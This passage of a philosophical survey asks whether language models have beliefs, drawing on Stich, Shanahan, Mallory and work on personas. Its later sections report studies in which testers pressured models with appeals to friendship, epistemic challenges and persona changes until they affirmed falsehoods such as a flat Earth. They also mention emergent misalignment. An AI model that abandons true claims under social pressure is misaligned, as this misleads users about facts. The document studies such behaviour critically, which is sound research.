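A simpler objection is that the success of psychology is puzzling if everyday ascriptions of belief are as vague as Stich says. In *Replies to Critics*, he grants that research is flourishing on how people form beliefs, how children come to understand other minds, and why autistic children may not, and that all of it seems to use the everyday notion of belief. He writes that he had naively assumed serious psychology would gradually turn into theories of computation, and it hadn't. He adds that these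 researchers might be using a different notion under the same name, though he thinks this unlikely.

Jenson (2015), in *The Belief Illusion*, tries to support the same step without relying on Stich's account. Scientists came to accept that molecules exist partly because thirteen different methods of counting them gave nearly the same number. Jenson argues that measurements of belief don't agree in this way, because what people say about their beliefs often differs radically from what they do. He concludes that cognitive science should drop the category, though he does not extend this conclusion to everyday speech. The test is easy to apply to a language model. In the McKinley example, the direct answers and the sorting task agree, so Jenson's argument gives no reason to deny that belief.

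The last step goes from "science has no use for beliefs" to "there are no beliefs". Philosophers who take this step usually assume that "belief" is a term in an everyday theory of behaviour, as "phlogiston" was in an old theory of burning. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, trace this assumption partly to a story by Wilfrid Sellars. He imagined ancestors who could talk only about things everyone can observe, until a genius called Jones proposed that inner episodes, rather like silent speech, explain why people act intelligently even when they say nothing. Jones's friends learned to apply the theory to one another and then to report their own thoughts. If the theory was bad, all those reports might be false, however sincere they were.

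Stich and Ravenscroft distinguish three claims: that folk psychology is a seriously mistaken theory, that a mature science won't mention beliefs, and that beliefs don't exist. They observe that explicit arguments from the second claim to the third are hard to find. Such an argument is needed, because couches exist even though no science has a use for the category. They also point out that philosophers mean several different things by "folk psychology", and that on some of these meanings it makes no claims and so can't be false.

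Readers have disagreed about whether Stich took this last step. Horgan and Woodward say he held that people don't have beliefs if mature psychology contains nothing that matches them. Marras, in *Stephen Stich's From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, reads the book as making a subtler claim about what is suitable for scientific explanation. Stich's later description of his position is closer to Marras's reading. His official claim was that scientific psychology shouldn't use the notion of belief, and he says this certainly doesn't entail that beliefs don't exist.

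### Stich's retreat, and what is left of the argument

Stich eventually decided that the claim that there are no beliefs had its own problems. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, he supposes that common sense is wrong about many features of belief. To conclude from this that there are no beliefs, one also needs a theory of what the word "belief" refers to. On a simple description theory, the word refers to whatever fits nearly all of the everyday theory of belief, so if nothing fits, there are no beliefs. But this makes it far too easy to conclude that something doesn't exist. Every current theory probably contains some mistakes, and if a few mistakes were enough, nothing we now believe in would exist.

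William Lycan prefers a theory on which "belief" refers to some natural kind that only mature psychology will reveal. We could then be wrong about a great deal and still be talking about beliefs. Stich objects that it becomes hard to see how anything could turn out not to exist. One might as well say that phlogiston was real because it was really oxygen, and that the chemists who believed in it were just wrong about a lot of things. In a paper with William Ramsey and Joseph Garon, which argued that some neural networks leave no room for separate beliefs, Stich had suggested that the right theory must lie somewhere in between. He came to think that there is no right theory of reference for cases like these, and that "there are no beliefs" is therefore very probably neither true nor false.

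Jenson reports that Stich argued in *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996) that the case against beliefs depends on which theory of reference is true, and that people's intuitions about reference vary too much to show which one is. He also became more cautious about science, and wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether a successful science can use categories such as belief.

The retreat does not affect the case of Mrs. T. Whether or not the concept of belief is useful in psychology, her case is still a reason to ask a model what assassination is as well as what happened to McKinley.

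The retreat raises a new problem for language models, although neither Stich nor Lycan was discussing them. On a moderate description theory, a model would have beliefs if its states fitted enough of what common sense says about belief, and the McKinley example shows part of what common sense says. On Lycan's theory, "belief" refers to whatever kind of state psychologists eventually find in people, and a model might answer every question perfectly without having a state of that kind. Lycan also expects beliefs to be states of sentient beings, which would exclude a model that feels nothing. If no fact makes one of these theories of reference the right one, there may be no fact about whether a model believes that McKinley was assassinated, even if we know everything about how the model works.

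An unsettled reference for "belief" would be a worse problem than the dependence on context that Stich found with dogs. If the museum and the philosopher disagree only because of context, they can clear up the disagreement by explaining what each wants to know. If the reference of "belief" is unsettled, neither that explanation nor any further test of the model will help. Stich's case that it is unsettled depends on an empirical premise that he says he can't defend in detail, so the conclusion is far from certain. People could also settle the reference by coming to use the word more definitely, as Schwitzgebel predicts.

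## The case that there is no believer, and the candidates for one

Someone can accept that people have beliefs, and that "belief" refers to something definite, and still deny that language models have any. On this view, even perfect answers about McKinley wouldn't show that the model believes he was assassinated, because the model lacks something every believer needs. Sceptics disagree about what that is. Some say it is contact with the world, others the intentions that give words their meaning, and others internal states whose function is to be true.

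### Likely words and the world

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argues that people misdescribe the questions they put to a model. When a user types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model continues with "Neil Armstrong", Shanahan thinks the user has, in an important sense, asked which words are likely to follow those words in the vast body of public text. The same applies to a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, and to "Twinkle twinkle". For us, the first concerns a real event, the second a fictional one, and the third is part of a rhyme, but for the bare model (the trained network by itself) they are all sequences with likely continuations.

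Shanahan is willing to grant that the network knows which words follow which, but he denies that this amounts to knowing facts. If knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" were the same as knowing where Burundi is, then knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" would be the same as knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense. Similarly, a network could encode that "assassinated" is likely to follow "McKinley was" without believing anything about McKinley.

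A chatbot is more than a bare network, and Shanahan agrees that it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs. But he thinks that a simple question-answering system cannot check its words against anything. A person asked which country is south of Rwanda can consult a map, ask someone who knows or argue the point with friends. Shanahan holds that something can have beliefs about the world only if it can update them appropriately in the light of evidence from that world.

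Pointing out that historians can't observe McKinley's death either doesn't answer Shanahan, because his requirement is for having any beliefs at all, and historians can check other things, such as whether it is raining. Goldstein and Levinstein have a better reply to a related challenge, symbol grounding, which is to explain how a system that receives only text could understand prompts about the external world. They argue that other people's writing could connect the model's states to McKinley. This may explain how those states could be about him, but it doesn't give the system a way to check them.

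Shanahan also claims that no mechanism in a bare network can be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. This seems too strong. The network that learned Othello from lists of moves had internal states that matched the board and affected its play, so training on sequences can produce states that vary with the facts behind the sequences.

In 2022, Shanahan was already discussing systems that look things up, see or act. He thought the intentional stance would become more compelling for a system that regularly consulted Wikipedia and corrected itself. He also imagined a system that makes guesses about an image, checks them, perhaps by asking a person, and is then retrained to stop making the false ones. He wrote that talk of belief would "perhaps be less problematic" for such a system. He was more doubtful about systems that only receive images, since one might report a dog when it had detected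 only a kennel. He was cautious about a robot that could follow an instruction to clear up a spillage, because its use of language was so limited.

Shanahan's later publications give little sign that he changed his mind about belief. In the abstract of the paper's 2024 journal version, he described such systems as "fundamentally not like us". *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) uses Wittgenstein's later writings to ask whether it could ever make sense to speak of AI agents as conscious, which is a different question from whether they have beliefs.

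An assistant that can search an archive, find an error in its account of McKinley's death and correct it has at least part of the capacity that Shanahan requires. It isn't an animal that learned language by living among other speakers, and he gives weight to that too. But he says he isn't defending a theory of belief. When he asks whether a system "really" has beliefs, he means whether we would still want to use the word once we knew more about how the system works, and people who know exactly how these systems work might still want to use it.

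### Arguments from mistakes and from training

Two other common arguments for scepticism are based on the mistakes models make and the way developers train them. Grzankowski, Keeling, Shevlin and Street reply to both in *Deflating Deflationism*.

Grzankowski and his colleagues compare the argument from mistakes to the case of a student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. The tutor should suspect that she has memorised the answers. Similarly, if small changes to a task make a model fail, perhaps it never had the ability that its earlier successes suggested. They accept this reasoning only where no other explanation of the failure is equally good. For example, models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but this is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning, because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than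 as letters.

People also make odd mistakes. Many will tell you how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark without noticing that it was Noah who built it, but nobody concludes that they have no beliefs about the Bible. It is unclear how closely a system has to resemble us to have beliefs. People typically feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against something they believe, but belief may not require that discomfort. The model in the McKinley example gives stable answers, so a sceptic would have to rely on failures elsewhere.

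The argument from training has two versions. One is that next-token prediction already explains the model's answers, so beliefs are superfluous. This works only if the two explanations compete and the one without beliefs is better. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that explaining what a person does by their neurons doesn't obviously compete with explaining it by their beliefs. They add that "it predicts the next token" would have applied just as well if the model had answered "pneumonia" instead of "assassinated".

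They allow that facts about training sometimes compete with an explanation in terms of mental states. If a model writes that it feels pain, the many human descriptions of pain in its training text may fully explain why. The McKinley example looks different. The training text explains why the model writes that McKinley was assassinated, but a historian's reading also explains why she says so, and it does this by explaining how she came to believe it.

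The other version is that a system with this kind of history can't have mental states at all. Emily Bender and her colleagues argue, for instance, that a model's text can't express an intention to communicate, because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and his colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent what people think and want, especially in posttraining, where its rewards depend on human preferences. They also think cognitive science is too young for anyone to say confidently which histories a mind requires.

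These replies remove some reasons for denying that models have beliefs, but they don't show that models have them. To argue that they do, Grzankowski and his colleagues turn to undemanding theories such as Fodor's, on which a belief is an internal state with the right content and the right causal powers. They suggest that even if human belief involves more than this, a model that met Fodor's conditions would have a genuine but thinner mental state, which they call an F-belief. This will persuade someone who already thinks that Fodor described something mental. A sceptic can accept that a model has F-beliefs but deny that they are beliefs, or even mental states.

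### Make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, begins by asking how people can learn from a chatbot's words when most theories of meaning imply that those words mean nothing. For example, someone who asks Apple's assistant Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou" has learned something. Mallory thinks that users are usually playing a game of make-believe, rather than being deluded about what they are dealing with.

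Mallory relies on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who calls a proposition fictional if the players of some game are supposed to imagine it. Objects called props help determine what they should imagine. An actor can use a banana as the dagger that stabs Caesar, regardless of what the farmer who grew it intended. Similarly, a string of text can make it fictional that somebody has asked a question, even though nobody has. People sometimes play such games to learn about the prop itself. If you hear that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you imagine Italy as a boot and learn where a real town is. Mallory thinks we treat pocket calculators similarly when we "ask" them for a sum. We rely on the "answer" because the marks on the screen correspond systematically to correct arithmetic.

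Mallory's main example is the program ELIZA. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, reported that his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, and he worried that such programs could cause delusions. Mallory doubts that she was deluded. If she had thought she was talking to a new kind of person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. More likely she was absorbed, as people are at the theatre, and didn't want a colleague reading over her shoulder.

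Mallory's theory is about what chatbots say, but it extends easily to belief. "The model believes that McKinley was assassinated" would then be literally false but true in the game. It would still be useful because it conveys something real about the prop, namely how the model will respond to other queries. This would explain why attributing beliefs predicts the model's behaviour so well even if there is no believer.

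However, Mallory doesn't give an independent reason to think that the attribution is literally false. He considers only delusion and make-believe because he has already accepted that chatbots' words are meaningless. If a model does have beliefs, people who say so are neither deluded nor pretending. He also separates whether a chatbot's words mean anything from whether its network represents anything. A parrot's brain may represent things even though its "speech" is meaningless. A representationalist could therefore agree with him about chatbot speech and still look for a belief about McKinley inside the network. Mallory limits the theory to the chatbots that existed when he wrote.

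### Words without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in detail for the claim about meaning that Mallory starts from. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Most people would judge what she said to be false, which suggests that her own intention determines what "bat" means here. "McKinley" is ambiguous too, since it has also been the name of a mountain in Alaska. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, the model's "McKinley" means the president only if the model has a suitable intention.

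They would accept a concept of the president that explains the model's use of the name, even without a conscious decision. But they argue that models lack even this. The software that divides text into tokens picks out frequent strings of characters rather than units of meaning, and it gives "bat" the same number whichever kind of bat the writer meant. The same sort of network can process proteins or brain scans, and they see no way for it to encode that its data are words. And because training rewards predicting tokens, they say any implicit beliefs a model might have are about which tokens occur together.

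The point about "bat" holds only for the first step of processing. After that, the network repeatedly changes each token's vector (its list of numbers) by drawing on the rest of the text. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe this process for "Michael Jordan plays". Information about "Michael" moves to the position of "Jordan", where the network forms a representation of the man and retrieves the fact that he plays basketball. A model could similarly come to treat "McKinley" differently after "President" and after "the height of Mount". So the network isn't limited to one representation for each word, though varying the representation isn't yet an intention.

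Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject Mandelkern and Linzen's suggestion that a model inherits the reference of a name from the people who wrote its training text. They cite Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. When he uses the name for his pet, it doesn't refer to the emperor, so borrowing a reference requires an intention to keep it. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such intention must be very slight, and see no clear argument that models can't have it.

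Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. They argue that if a community wrote the same strings in English* that we write in English, a network trained on them would plausibly end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so it can't be responding to what the words mean. But someone who thinks that reference depends on the surrounding community can reply that both networks' words are meaningful despite the identical weights, and that they refer to different things, as Tom's and Dick's "Ike" did in Stich's example.

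Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that readers supply "ersatz meaning" by treating the text as if a competent speaker had written it. But their argument does little to show that models lack beliefs, because one of its premises is that models lack the attitudes that meaning requires. Anyone who thinks the model believes something about McKinley has a reason to reject that premise. The case against belief therefore depends on their points about tokens and training.

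### Truth as the standard for belief

Even if a model's states represent the world, they might not be beliefs. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief but not for imagining. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Hase and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant when you aren't. There is nothing wrong with imagining this, but if you believe it, your belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes you a more confident cook.

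The states of a network that has only been pretrained seem to have a different standard. Their function is to help the network assign the right probabilities to the next token. If newspapers and textbooks had all reported that McKinley died of pneumonia, a state that represented him as dying of pneumonia would be false, but it would perform its function perfectly by helping the network predict those texts. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that pretrained models don't generally have beliefs, even if they contain detailed models of the world.

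The same reasoning applies to norms of coherence, such as the norm against believing both a proposition and its negation. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, but a language model learns from text that contains plenty, so a pretrained network that reproduces them is doing what it should. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish between being irrational and being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she breaks a norm that applies to her. They argue that a pretrained network is more like a toaster, which is arational because no such norm applies to it.

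They don't think this holds for every language model. In posttraining, people can reward answers for being truthful as well as for being helpful or concise. States that survive because they contribute to truthful answers can acquire truth as part of their standard, and so can become beliefs. The same might happen if developers connect a model to a camera, or train it on text chosen for accuracy. Text that merely happened to be true wouldn't be enough, because a state's standard depends on what the state is supposed to do.

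Shanahan, by contrast, thinks posttraining only slightly changes the question we put to a model. The question becomes which words are likely to come next *and* would win the approval of users and raters. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge a version of this worry, since raters can reward only what they believe to be true, but I don't think this rules out truth as the standard.

A child also learns about McKinley from teachers who reward the answers they believe, and she still ends up with beliefs that are defective if false.

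Coherence norms also apply to degrees of belief, which Hofweber and colleagues propose to calculate from the network's own probabilities. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, as(p), and of all those that dissent, ds(p), and ignore the rest:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose a model is asked whether McKinley was assassinated, and assenting replies have a total probability of 0.72, dissenting replies 0.08 and evasive ones 0.20. Leaving out the evasive replies, the model's degree of belief that he was assassinated is 0.72/0.80 = 0.9, and coherence requires a degree of belief of 0.1 that he was not. Unlike counting answers in repeated trials, this method doesn't depend on which tokens happen to be sampled. But Hofweber and colleagues offer it as a measure of how strongly a model believes something, assuming that it has beliefs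 at all, so a high value can't be used to refute a sceptic who doubts that it does.

### Roles and the assistant

If there is a belief about McKinley, something must have it. According to an early account, which Beckmann and Butlin trace to work by Shanahan and others, a language model can play a wide range of characters. One could conclude from this that there is no believer, only short-lived characters and the network that produces them, which is deeply unlike an individual agent.

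An actor who plays McKinley's doctor may announce that the president will recover, but she has her own beliefs about how the play ends. On the role-play view, a language model performs without having anything like the actor's own beliefs. If a user asks the model to play a conspiracy theorist who thinks that McKinley died peacefully in bed, it could deny the assassination in English and German, infer what follows from that denial and resist correction. A sceptic can ask why the assistant's stable affirmations that McKinley was assassinated should express a belief if these stable denials don't.

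One difference is that the model returns to the assistant character by default. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argues on its Alignment Science Blog that users interact primarily with this Assistant persona and that its traits largely explain how the system behaves. The post contrasts two views of what lies behind the persona. In one, the network has its own agency and only playacts the assistant, for inscrutable reasons. If so, the twenty answers may not reveal what the network itself believes. In the other, the network is like a simulation engine and the assistant is like a person inside the simulation. If that view is right, the assistant is the obvious candidate for the believer.

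### Weights, conversations and personas

Chalmers ties the believer, or quasi-believer, to the thread of a conversation, and Beckmann and Butlin describe how he reaches this view by eliminating the alternatives. He rules out the model, as defined by its weights, because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts to have one coherent set of beliefs. He also rules out a particular piece of hardware, because one conversation may move between servers in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once.

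A virtual instance, which is the model running on one conversation wherever the hardware is, avoids these problems. But some services switch models partway through a conversation, so the user talks to two successive instances. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the last. Congdon (2025), however, thinks in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that the search for a physical location fails, and that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model's quasi-beliefs are actual beliefs.

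Goldstein and Lederman also treat each conversation as an agent. As Beckmann and Butlin explain, Goldstein and Lederman want to attribute coherent, fairly simple beliefs and desires without dividing the system more finely than necessary, and the model as a whole fails this test. Suppose a user pastes in a convincing forgery which says that McKinley died of pneumonia, and the model accepts it. In another conversation, the model still says that he was assassinated. These answers contradict each other if they come from one agent, but they make sense if they come from two agents with different evidence.

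The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that nothing persists even through one conversation, because only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of processing to the next. That is much less than the memories and desires that connect a person's past to her present. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also passes information from earlier steps to later ones. For each token, it stores "keys", which work like index entries, and "values", which contain information. When it processes a later token, it compares a "query" with the stored keys and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. In Llama 3 70B, each of the 80 layers stores 8 key-value pairs per token, so a prediction at the 101st token uses 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 values from earlier tokens, each made up of 128 numbers.

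Birch could answer that the same model can recompute all of this from the transcript, so the links add nothing that the transcript and weights don't already determine. That is true, but earlier processing still contributes to later answers. Beckmann and Butlin think these links also favour virtual instances over threads. When a service switches to a different model, the new one generally can't use the stored keys and values and has to start again from the text.

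They also introduce two views that give personas a larger role. On the instance-persona view, the subject is a persona within one conversation, while on the model-persona view it is a persona that the same model can produce in many conversations. Part of their evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, produces a broadly "evil" persona that also appears in unrelated contexts. Researchers have also found persona vectors, which are directions in a network's activation space that correspond to whole profiles of dispositions. This suggests that personas have a basis inside the network and aren't just a way for readers to interpret its text, but it doesn't show that each persona has its own beliefs about history. The assistant and the conspiracy theorist might use the same stored information about McKinley, which one reports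 and the other denies.

The choice of subject changes what the original test measures.

| Possible believer | What twenty fresh conversations test |
|---|---|
| The model, defined by its weights | One subject, twenty times |
| A piece of hardware | An unknown number of subjects, depending on where the service sends each query |
| A virtual instance or a thread | Twenty subjects, once each |
| A persona within one conversation | Twenty subjects, once each |
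| A persona across a model's conversations | One subject, twenty times, if the same persona answers each query |

If the believers are instances, their agreement is like that of twenty pupils who learned from the same textbook, and it is better evidence about the textbook than about any one pupil. To examine one instance more closely, a tester could copy a conversation at some point and ask each copy a different question. The copies would share a past but couldn't see one another's answers, so they couldn't repeat them. This may matter, because *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* reports that evidence from the same instance generally improves predictions.

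For a fact as well known as McKinley's assassination, the model, its instances and its usual persona will nearly always give the same answer, so predicting it doesn't require choosing which of them is the believer. The choice matters when their answers differ, as when a user asks for the conspiracy theorist halfway through a conversation and the same instance affirms the assassination and then denies it. If the instance is the believer, the denial could be pretense, but then we have to explain why the answer it gave as the assistant was sincere. If personas are the believers, the two answers can belong to different subjects, but then a user can create a new believer just by asking for one.

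## How stable the answers are under rewording, pressure and long conversations

The McKinley example assumes a model whose answers never change. Real models come fairly close when a tester rewords a question about a famous fact. Their answers change more often when someone argues with them at length, or when other text already fills the context window.

### Rewording and repetition

In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave models the same factual sentence in several wordings, each with a gap to fill, and the models often filled the gap differently depending on the wording. Later models do better on plain facts. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Moore and colleagues, who found that models answered simple factual questions fairly consistently after rewording, translation or a change of format, but were less consistent on controversial topics.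 By this standard McKinley's death is an easy case, except that Yoon and colleagues found models had trouble with "not".

However, giving the same answer every time is weaker evidence of belief than it looks. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Illusions of Confidence?* that a model could answer a factual question identically on every attempt and still stop giving that answer after mild interference from other text in its context. They therefore propose scoring how well a model's answers fit together across a neighbourhood of related questions. For McKinley's assassination, these might include who shot him and who became president afterwards. A model could score perfectly for repeating "Yes, he was assassinated" and still score poorly across the related questions.

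Repeating a question can itself move the answer. Suppose pₙ is the probability that a model gives to an answer the nth time someone asks. If it has learned nothing in between, its probabilities shouldn't drift in any predictable direction, so

E[pₙ₊₁ | p₁, …, pₙ] = pₙ

Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. *From Drift to Coherence* (ICML 2026) reports that models break this rule when asked for a series of answers to one multiple-choice question. The probabilities drift at first and then settle. This can't affect a test that asks about McKinley in twenty fresh conversations, but it could affect one that puts every query in the same conversation, as a tester must if each conversation is a separate believer.

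### Arguing with the model

Sokol and colleagues wanted to know whether models have core beliefs, which are so central that people keep them even when they can't answer an argument against them, such as Ludwig Wittgenstein's example, "I have hands". The researchers chose five candidates and paired each with a false claim: that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, and that 2 + 2 = 5.

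In each test the model first rejects the falsehood. The tester then tries to trap it in a contradiction between that rejection and something else it has agreed to. Sokol and colleagues call the set of possible conversations an adversarial dialogue tree, because each challenge depends partly on the model's earlier replies. In a relational challenge, the tester asks the model to trust them as a friend or partner. In an epistemic challenge, the tester says that the model only repeats its training data and so doesn't know anything. The tester can also turn the model's earlier concessions against it, or criticise its debating habits, such as granting an abstract point and then refusing to act on it. None of these challenges gives evidence about the facts in dispute, such as the shape of the Earth or the government of Spain.

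In October 2025 Sokol and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models. All eight abandoned correct answers under pressure from a tester, usually within three to eight turns. They most easily abandoned the correct answer about Spain's capital, once the tester had got them to agree that friendship requires trust. Arithmetic took the longest, and the models abandoned their correct answers after they agreed that mathematical truths are conventions.

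Sokol and colleagues repeated the tests on eight newer models in February 2026. In a supplement dated March 2026, they describe how six of these models behaved.

| Model | Behaviour under the standard script |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Kept all five propositions through 65 turns, while offering to treat a falsehood as a hypothesis |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Kept all five and described the user's strategy as manipulation |
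| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kept all five and, when pressed on 2 + 2 = 5, ended the conversation |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Affirmed that evolution is false, then took it back under further pressure |
| GPT-5-mini | Gave up all five, but returned to some of them later |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | Affirmed that the Earth is flat when told to choose between the user and its training text |

The three firmest models held out for all 65 turns, 13 for each proposition. The May abstract of *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* says that even the more stable models eventually failed, but that refers to a different test. The March abstract had already said that the newer models failed under pressure, and the supplement describes one such failure. The testers gave GPT-5.2 a "friendly" personality in its instructions and argued with it at length about the Moon landing. It withdrew its claim that the landing happened and said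 that, if it had to give a probability, it would give 50 per cent.

A revised version of the paper explains the other failures. When a newer model resisted, the testers moved to a second stage. Borrowing from Descartes and Kant, they argued that a system that can't check its own reasoning without circularity isn't entitled to reject any particular claim. If this didn't work, they stopped discussing the claim and criticised how the model was arguing. Every model that had held out until then gave way. Three models did therefore resist the standard script, as the supplement reports, but the testers eventually found something that worked on them, as stated in the abstract.

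Sokol and colleagues count a model as giving way even if it only suspends judgement openly, rather than endorsing the falsehood, and they don't report how often each happened. They ran each conversation five times and recorded a failure if the model gave way even once. A model that gave way in a fifth of all runs would therefore fail about two-thirds of these tests if the runs were independent, since 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67. The results show that a determined user can make a model give way, but not how often an ordinary user would.

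Some of the failures in the supplement also look like make-believe. DeepSeek Reasoner agreed to reason from the user's perspective about 2 + 2 = 5, but added that its replies would not be claims about the world outside the conversation. The supplement marks this as giving way, although the revised version says it excludes answers explicitly framed as hypothetical. Several prompts in the script also mistakenly have the user tell the model that it lacks certainty about claims like "The Earth is flat". A model could agree with that while being sure that the Earth is round.

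It is unclear whose beliefs the "friendly" test measures. Sokol and colleagues infer that GPT-5.2's usual firmness is a rhetorical tool, because people with real core beliefs keep them when their manner changes. But if personas are the believers, the friendly persona may be a different believer from the usual assistant, and its doubts about Apollo needn't be evidence that the assistant lacks the belief.

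Other studies suggest that the kind of pressure matters as much as the amount. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Beliefs?*, tried to persuade six models over several turns. Llama 3.2-3B, a small model, made 82.5 per cent of its changes at the first turn, so the length of the conversation mattered little for that model. According to *What happens when you try to change an LLM's mind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defended their stated positions about equally firmly, and GPT-4o differed sharply from the other two only when the user challenged its identity as an AI system. The evidence is a single forum post, but it may help to explain why arguments about a model's training succeeded where appeals to friendship had failed.

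The wording of the challenge may also matter. Du, Kümpel and colleagues, in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, classify the ways users express beliefs to test when models follow the user and when they keep to their prior knowledge. A user can presuppose a claim instead of asserting it, for example by asking "Which doctor treated McKinley's fatal pneumonia?" A model that corrects the statement that McKinley died of pneumonia might still answer this question by naming a doctor.

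*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, calls a model belief-consistent if, on average, it doesn't defer to users more often when its confidence is high than when it is low. Suppose a model backs down on 10 per cent of questions where its confidence is 0.95 and on 30 per cent of those where it is 0.6. It passes, and so would a much more deferential model with rates of 60 and 80 per cent. If the first model's rates were swapped, it would fail, even though it would back down just as often overall, given equal numbers of both kinds of question. The test is useful because it separates how deferential a model is from whether anything like a degree of belief guides its answers. It doesn't check whether the model's stated probabilities match the bets it places.

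### Long contexts

A model's answers can also change when nobody is trying to change them. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task, and then asked the question again. For 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns, two models debated the issue, or one spent ten rounds trying to persuade the other. For 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control, the model read up to 80,000 words by a political or historical figure, or did its own web research. The table gives the percentage of stated answers that changed. Its persuasion figures are for attempts that used relevant information.

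| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |

Some of these changes might be due to chance. But GPT-5 changed only 1.7 per cent of its political answers after research, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the 13.5 per cent it changed after reading.

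The choice of questions matters more. Geng and colleagues chose safety requests that one model accepted and another refused, and moral issues on which models often disagree. If a person changed her mind about a hard moral dilemma after ten rounds of discussion, we might praise her for listening. We can infer little from a high rate of change on questions like these about whether the same models would abandon the claim that McKinley was assassinated.

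The reading results are harder to describe as learning. Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most relevant to each survey topic and repeated the test on a smaller set of questions. Grok 4 had changed 90 per cent of its answers after reading the full conservative texts, and it still changed 83 to 90 per cent with up to 200 sentences missing. Its answers apparently shifted with the text's general outlook rather than with what it said about the topic. However, the researchers selected the sentences by similarity in meaning, which could have missed some relevant arguments.

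Consistency is harder to measure in long conversations, because a model may change its answer simply by making a mistake as the text grows. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, an ACL conference paper, by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. If the question were "Which of these presidents was assassinated?" and the options were Lincoln, Garfield, McKinley and Kennedy, a model that switched from McKinley to Garfield would be inconsistent even though both answers were right. They found that making models larger did not by itself improve consistency. Further training on code and mathematics did, but it also produced more logical failures.

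OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek have all released newer models since these experiments. Sokol and colleagues found that resistance to the standard script rose sharply between two sets of models tested only four months apart, so none of the percentages is a good guide to how current models would do.

### What a changed answer proves

A model might change its answer because it revised a belief on good evidence, yielded to pressure, or never had a view. Only the last reason directly implies that it had no belief.

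Believers should revise their beliefs in response to evidence, but models have not always done this well. Sokol and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Wilie and colleagues, which found that large models did little better than chance on structured tests of belief revision. The models sometimes changed their answers too readily and sometimes kept answers they should have changed. A good test of stability therefore needs both challenges that should change a model's answer and challenges that shouldn't.

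Yielding to pressure is harder to interpret. A guest who agrees with her host that the Moon landing was faked may have been persuaded, or she may just want to avoid an argument. Her later behavior would help show which. Once GPT-4o had affirmed that the Earth is flat, it went on to describe ships fading into haze and a sun circling overhead like a lamp. Sokol and colleagues note that such elaboration is typical of belief but also compatible with merely supposing something. A task in which the truth matters would be a better test. For example, if a model has just agreed that McKinley died of pneumonia, the tester could ask it to correct a museum's records. If it leaves "assassination" as the cause of death, its agreement was only verbal.

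After Gemini 3 Pro recovered, it explained that it had affirmed that evolution is false in order to fit the user's framework. This suggests that it had kept its belief in evolution all along, but the explanation is also the model's output and could be a plausible story made up afterwards.

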